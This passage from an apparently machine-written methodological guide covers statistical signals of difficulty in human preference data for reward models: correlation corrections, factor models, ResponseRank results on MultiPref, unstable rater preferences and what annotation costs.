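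The formula also assumes that the errors in the two signals are independent. When Li and Ni calculated both scores from the same training run, the errors correlated at 0.28. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 made the estimate 0.15 too high. They avoided this by taking each score from a different run, and the correction then raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. The equivalent for human signals is to collect the two signals from different raters.

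### What else raises or lowers a correlation

A rater who misreads a prompt may hesitate, report low confidence and then vote against everyone else. If all three signals come from that rater, the signals will correlate even though other people found the pair easy. This may have happened in the educational scoring study, where the same three experts supplied both the votes and the times used to calculate the correlation of 0.323. Careless clicking can produce a negative correlation between time and disagreement.

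Length can also make two signals move together. Suppose length has a correlation of 0.5 with annotation time and 0.4 with disagreement. This alone would produce a correlation of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 between time and disagreement. If the observed correlation is 0.25, the adjusted one is

(0.25 − 0.20) / √((1 − 0.5²) × (1 − 0.4²)) = 0.06

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* warns of the same problem with model confidence. The experts took longer on decisions where the models were less confident, with rank correlations between time and confidence of −0.43 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.27 for GPT-5.4 nano and −0.18 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But long conversations take people longer to score and may also make models less sure, whether or not the conversations are ambiguous. Since long texts may really be harder to judge, it's best to publish the correlation both with and without adjusting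 for length.

To control for topic, you can calculate the correlation within each topic and average the results. Khorasani and colleagues took a similar precaution by shuffling strengths only among pairs from the same domain, so that differences between domains, such as code and conversation, could not create the association they were testing. To control for differences between raters, you can first standardise strength, confidence and time within each rater.

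These adjustments work only as well as you can measure what you are adjusting for. Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate this with a simulation in which hot weather increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49 over 120 days. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, reduced it only to 0.33. Word counts are exact, so adjusting for length is fairly safe. Topic labels and estimates of a rater's skill are noisier, so adjusting for them can leave part of a spurious correlation in place.

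Filtering usually lowers a correlation because it leaves less variation in difficulty. If two normally distributed signals correlate at 0.60, removing the hardest 30% of pairs according to one of them lowers the correlation to about 0.47. HelpSteer2 left roughly 30% of its pairs out of training. Filtering can also create a correlation, and the HelpSteer3 cleaning rule would do so even if the votes were random.

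Coarse scales limit correlations too. If a share p of pairs have a split vote and the rest are unanimous, no signal can have a rank correlation with disagreement above √(3p(1 − p)). This limit is 0.87 when half the pairs are split, but only 0.52 when 10% are, as in the educational study. The weakest of the three models in that study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, used three confidence values, nearly all close to 100%. But GPT-5.4 nano used 36 values and did worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, which used 13, so a finer scale alone isn't enough.

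Finally, a correlation can miss a U-shaped relation. Suppose the pairs are sorted into fifths by annotation time, and raters disagree on 40% of pairs in the fastest and slowest fifths, 25% in the second and fourth, and 15% in the middle. Time is then quite informative about disagreement, but the correlation between them is zero. Plotting the disagreement rate for each fifth takes a few minutes and would reveal the U shape.

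### One difficulty or several

With at least four signals, you can test whether a single underlying difficulty explains all their correlations. In a one-factor model, each signal equals that difficulty multiplied by a weight, called a loading, plus noise that is independent of the other signals. The correlation between any two signals is then the product of their loadings.

It follows that, for signals 1 to 4,

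r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃

because each side is the product of the same four loadings. If the three products clearly differ, one difficulty isn't enough.

The following correlations are invented. They assume 2,000 pairs and a separate group of raters for each signal. The reliabilities are 0.25 for disagreement, 0.50 for weak preference, and 0.40 each for low confidence and time.

| Signals | Raw correlation | Divide by | Corrected correlation |
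|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement and weak preference | 0.14 | √(0.25 × 0.50) = 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Disagreement and low confidence | 0.14 | √(0.25 × 0.40) = 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Disagreement and time | 0.17 | √(0.25 × 0.40) = 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Weak preference and low confidence | 0.38 | √(0.50 × 0.40) = 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Weak preference and time | 0.16 | √(0.50 × 0.40) = 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Low confidence and time | 0.16 | √(0.40 × 0.40) = 0.40 | 0.40 |

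Five of the raw correlations look negligible but are moderate to strong after correction. The correction also widens each confidence interval by the same factor as it increases the correlation. For disagreement and time, the 95% interval is about 0.13 to 0.21 before correction and, even if the reliabilities are exactly right, about 0.40 to 0.67 after it.

The first product of raw correlations is 0.38 × 0.17 = 0.065, and the other two are both 0.14 × 0.16 = 0.022. With 2,000 independent pairs, chance would rarely produce a difference this large, so a single difficulty doesn't fit the correlations. We don't need the signals' reliabilities for this test, because correcting the correlations for unreliability would divide all three products by the same number.

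A model with two kinds of difficulty does fit, where one affects weak preference and low confidence and the other affects disagreement and time. The two difficulties have a correlation of √(0.022/0.065), or about 0.59. In real data, the first might come mainly from near-ties and the second from unclear prompts.

Statistical software can fit both models and compare how well they reproduce the correlations. With four signals, the one-factor model has four loadings to reproduce six correlations, so it can fit poorly. With only three signals, it has three loadings for three correlations and will fit almost any data.

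A simpler method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of signals that captures the most variation. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) applied it to various scores of how difficult images are for neural networks in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*. The first component captured about 85% of the variation and weighted the scores almost equally, which they interpret as a common notion of difficulty.

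Kwok and colleagues averaged most of their scores over 40 training runs, which removed nearly all the noise, so the first component of noisier human signals can't be expected to hold 85% of the variance. In the invented example, it holds 40%. With the reliabilities in that example, it would hold only 54% even if all four signals measured exactly the same thing.

Regression is a poor substitute for these tests. Reported strength and confidence may measure the same thing even if both predict agreement and each remains statistically significant after adjusting for the other. Westfall and Yarkoni show that two noisy measures of one thing will often both remain significant, because each contains information that noise has removed from the other. With reliabilities of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and a sample of 300, this happens over 65% of the time, and it happens more often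 with larger samples.

A factor model can also find a second difficulty that doesn't exist. If the same people had reported both strength and confidence in the invented example, a habit of answering every question cautiously could have produced the 0.38.

Conversely, the one-factor model could fit perfectly even though disagreement partly measures something other than difficulty. Divided opinion raises disagreement but may not change the other signals, and a factor model treats anything that affects only one signal as noise. The corrected correlations would show the problem because they would stay well below 1. Divided opinion reappears when new raters judge the same pairs, so it counts towards the reliability of disagreement.

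## Choosing signals to collect and interpreting conflicts between them

Correlations show how much two signals overlap, but a dataset builder also has to decide which signals are worth paying for. Kaufmann and colleagues compared agreement, reported strength and annotation time as signals for training reward models on MultiPref.

### Three signals in one training experiment

Their method, ResponseRank, has three steps:

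1. Sort the comparisons into groups within which the signal should mean the same thing, such as the judgments of a single rater.
2. Rank the comparisons in each group from the strongest apparent preference to the weakest, and add a dummy entry with a score gap of zero at the bottom.
3. Train the reward model so that its score gaps (the preferred response's score minus the other's) reproduce the ranking.

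The dummy entry pushes every preferred response's score above its rival's. To calculate the probability of a ranking, the method picks entries one at a time from those still unranked, and each entry's chance is proportional to exp(gap). Suppose the model currently gives two comparisons gaps of 2 and 1. If the signal ranks the gap of 2 first, the ranking's probability is

e²/(e² + e + 1) × e/(e + 1) = 0.49

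If the signal ranks the gap of 1 first, the probability is only 0.22, so the loss is higher and training pushes the two gaps towards that order. A comparison alone in its group gets the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

Kaufmann and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model 30 times for each signal, using a different random split of the data for each run. They held out 2,000 pairs and sampled one of the four votes on each remaining pair to imitate a typical dataset. Dropping ties and very long responses left about 5,800 comparisons for training. The main test was RewardBench 2, a benchmark that measures whether a reward model scores good responses above bad ones.

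| Signal used for ranking | RewardBench 2 | 95% interval | Original RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry baseline) | 52.6 | ±1.0 | 78.4 |
| Agreement | 55.6 | ±0.9 | 80.0 |
| Reported strength | 53.2 | ±1.2 | 79.2 |
| Annotation time | 47.2 | ±2.0 | 74.0 |
| Random order | 47.7 | ±1.7 | 76.3 |

Ranking by agreement raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points. Ranking by reported strength raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414), though the data are also compatible with a gain of about two points. Ranking by annotation time did no better than a random order, and both scored about five points below the baseline.

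### Why agreement had an advantage

The agreement score drew on far more information than the other two signals because it includes the preference strength that all four raters reported. A clear preference counts as 1, a slight one as 0.5 and a tie as 0. The score is the total for one response minus the total for the other, divided by four. Four slight votes for one response therefore score 0.5, and so do three clear votes against one clear vote, since (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

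Reported strength, by contrast, was one rater's answer on a two-level scale. Slight preferences outnumbered clear ones, so 33.1% of comparisons could not be matched with one of a different strength and were left out of the ranking. The rest mostly formed rankings of two, while agreement produced rankings of 4.58 comparisons on average. Agreement still beat the baseline when the researchers limited its rankings to two, so longer rankings aren't the whole explanation. A fairer test would use the same four raters for both signals and compare their vote split with the average strength of their preferences.

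The random order also shows that ranking by noise does harm. Reported strength scored 5.5 points higher than the random order, so it probably carried useful information, though barely enough to outweigh the harm from ranking. The gap somewhat overstates the value of reported strength, because the comparisons without a partner were not harmed.

The time recorded in MultiPref covers much more than the choice, because the form also asked which response was more helpful, truthful and harmless, and why. For the typical rater, time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with the agreement score, meaning that slower judgments went with slightly less agreement. Across all raters, the correlation with agreement was −0.05. Noise in the two measures weakens the correlation, but correcting for it with assumed reliabilities of 0.5 for time and 0.3 for agreement only changes −0.08 to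 about −0.21.

A signal's usefulness in training is also a poor measure of how well it tracks difficulty. Kaufmann and colleagues also used the same agreement scores as soft labels, which train the model to assign, say, a 75% probability to the preferred response instead of 100%. The gain was 0.5 points (p = 0.314) instead of 3.0, although the signal and the pairs were the same.

### Extra votes or extra pairs

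Ranking by agreement matched the baseline's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair needed four votes, so the method used about 2.8 times as many votes as the baseline.

With a similar number of votes, collecting single votes on more pairs worked much better than collecting several votes on fewer pairs. The models that used agreement scored 37.7 with 20% of the pairs and 41.2 with 30%, which took 0.8 and 1.2 times as many votes as the baseline. The baseline scored 52.6 on the full set. Smaller training sets also meant fewer training steps, which may exaggerate the difference. The baseline had also stopped improving as pairs were added (it scored 52.7 with 90% of them), so in a larger dataset, extra votes per pair might help more than extra pairs.

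### Judgments that express no stable preference

Using any of the signals so far means assuming that the rater has a preference to report. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often don't have one. They start from a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer only because they were asked.

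Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of answer. The examples are PRISM scores for single responses, not comparisons. In each example, one person scored the same response to the same prompt more than once.

| Kind of answer | What the rater does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a preference | Scored a friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind | Scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54 |
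| Measurement artifact | Misreads the response or the task | Scored a response that only repeated the prompt 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real view, which may still be unsettled | Scored agreement with a political claim 63 and 85 |

The researchers found 44 inconsistent cases with scores at least 15 points apart, and classed 25 as non-attitudes. This proportion doesn't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency. The classification also depended on whether a researcher could imagine having a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges counted as non-attitudes.

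The paper also reports a broader figure: the median PRISM rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56.4% of pairs with similar prompts. This is harder to accept because the pairs appear to include different models' answers to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that instability biases results. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the more inconsistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the other half. But inconsistency here means a wide spread of scores across different prompts on one theme, so a rater who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones can count as inconsistent.

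The argument still matters for preference comparisons, though scores may overstate the problem. Someone who scores a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next might always prefer the friendlier of two greetings. But a forced choice produces a winner even when the rater doesn't care.

One objection is that a person who picks response A 75% of the time has a weak preference, which a reward model can learn from. Ghafouri and colleagues agree, except when the person has no preference or when wording and order decide the answer. Another objection is that the raters weren't paying attention. They reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, but someone can pass a check and still click carelessly on a greeting.

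Votes from different raters can't show whether the raters disagree or have no preference, since random answers look just like divided opinion. Reported strength and confidence help only if raters admit that they have no preference, which an "unsure" option makes easier. Very fast answers are at most a hint that a rater has no preference.

The most direct test is to ask the same rater again, preferably with the order of the two responses swapped. A rater without a preference will choose the same response about half the time. In the earlier example of divided opinion, each rater would repeat their choice 79% of the time. Telling 79% from 50% takes about 31 repeat judgments by the formula used earlier for votes (2.63/0.29²). That is too many for one pair, but feasible for a group of similar pairs, such as all those where raters split over length.

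Repeating a judgment won't reveal that two raters understand "helpful" differently, since each can apply their own meaning consistently. Asking for reasons might.

### What conflicting signals suggest

The last column separates what a study supports from what is only inference.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next step | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split votes, high strength or confidence | Divided opinion | Check for factual errors, then look at length, format and refusals; keep every vote | Partly supported: Zhang and colleagues traced most conflicts with at least one clear preference to taste or unclear prompts |
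| Split votes, low strength | Near-tie | Treat the pair as a tie or give it less weight | Inference, though people often reversed slight preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* |
| Unanimous but slow | Long text, or effort to find a hidden gap | Adjust the time for length and keep the label | Length: supported by Kaufmann and colleagues. Effort: inference |
| Unanimous but unsure | Possible shared ignorance | Ask an expert | Inference |
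| Split votes, one very fast rater | Possible carelessness | Check whether the rater's other fast answers match other people's choices | Inference: Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that fast raters may do worse work, but didn't test it |
| A rater reverses a confident choice | No stable preference, or carelessness | Repeat more judgments of the same kind | Supported for scores by Ghafouri and colleagues; inference for comparisons |

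A real pair from MultiPref shows how two rows can apply at once. The prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace is a better gift. One response lists things to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal taste. Zhang and colleagues use it as an example of disagreement about length. The ratings below are invented:

| Rater | Choice | Strength | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
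| 1 | Long | Clear | 110 seconds |
| 2 | Long | Clear | 85 seconds |
| 3 | Short | Clear | 70 seconds |
| 4 | Short | Clear | 6 seconds |

The even split and clear preferences suggest divided opinion, but rater 4 answered quickly and may have been careless. Without that vote, the other three still hold clear preferences on both sides, so carelessness can't explain the whole conflict. Rater 4 may also have had a good reason to answer quickly, since anyone who dislikes long answers can see at a glance which one is shorter. If this rater's other fast answers usually match other people's choices, the vote should stay. More votes would help estimate how many people prefer the short answer, but they wouldn't make the two sides agree.

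Suppose four raters judge the two answers to the question about the live wire in a British plug. All four choose blue and rate it much better, but they take a long time and report low confidence. The unanimous votes and strong preferences make the pair look easy, while the slow responses and low confidence make it look hard. The answers are too short for reading time to explain the delay.

Another rater with the same half-remembered knowledge would probably make the same guess, so a fifth vote isn't worth paying for. An electrician would say the live wire is brown. Without the confidence question, this pair would probably have entered the training data with the wrong label and been treated as easy.

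### What to collect and what it costs

The costs below are for a dataset of 10,000 pairs with one vote each. They assume that each judgment takes 90 seconds and costs 50 cents, the price in an example by Ghafouri and colleagues. The three seconds allowed for an extra click are a guess.

| Addition | Extra cost | Share of the original $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Another vote on every pair | $5,000 | 100% |
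| A strength or confidence question on every pair | About $170 | 3% |
| Repeating 5% of judgments | $250 | 5% |
| Logged timestamps | Almost nothing, apart from cleaning | About 0% |
| Response similarity | Almost nothing | About 0% |

For every pair, it makes sense to collect one vote with a tie option, the reported strength of preference, timestamps, and the length and similarity of the responses. The form should ask for the choice first and log the time of that choice separately from the final submission, so that the measured decision time excludes time spent on other questions.

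A random sample of about 1,000 pairs could then get three more votes each and a confidence question, for roughly $1,600. The sample has to be random because pairs chosen for looking suspicious don't represent the dataset. The sample would show which of the cheap signals best predicts disagreement in that dataset, and the builder could use that signal to decide where to buy more votes. Including repeats of 5% of the original judgments, the whole plan costs about $7,000, compared with $20,000 for four votes on every pair.

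The sample is for measuring difficulty and is unlikely to improve training much by itself. In Kaufmann and colleagues' experiment, the gain on RewardBench 2 disappeared when about 75% of the comparisons had no agreement data. Collecting several votes per pair is more useful for pairs reserved for testing reward models, because a wrong label there distorts every model's score.

Asking a rater to judge the same pair again costs as much as asking a new rater. The repeat is better for checking whether individual preferences are stable, while a new rater adds more to an estimate of how many people prefer each response. Repeats are therefore most useful for types of pair that split raters strongly, and for checking people who will judge thousands of pairs.

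Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. They also recommend at least 15–20 repeats per rater, which is easy to reach in their example, where each person judges 2,000 items. MultiPref's raters judged about 225 pairs each, so repeating 5% would give about 11 repeats per rater. HelpSteer2's raters judged about 75 each, which would give about 4.

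Even 20 repeats are too few to measure one rater's consistency well. A rater who makes the same choice on 15 of 20 could have a true rate of anywhere from about 53% to 89%, so they might be clicking almost at random or have very stable preferences. Pooling 400 repeats across raters narrows the range to about four points either way, which is enough to compare types of pair. Ghafouri and colleagues reserve a fuller retest, repeating 20–30% of items after one or two weeks, for research and for datasets that many people will use.
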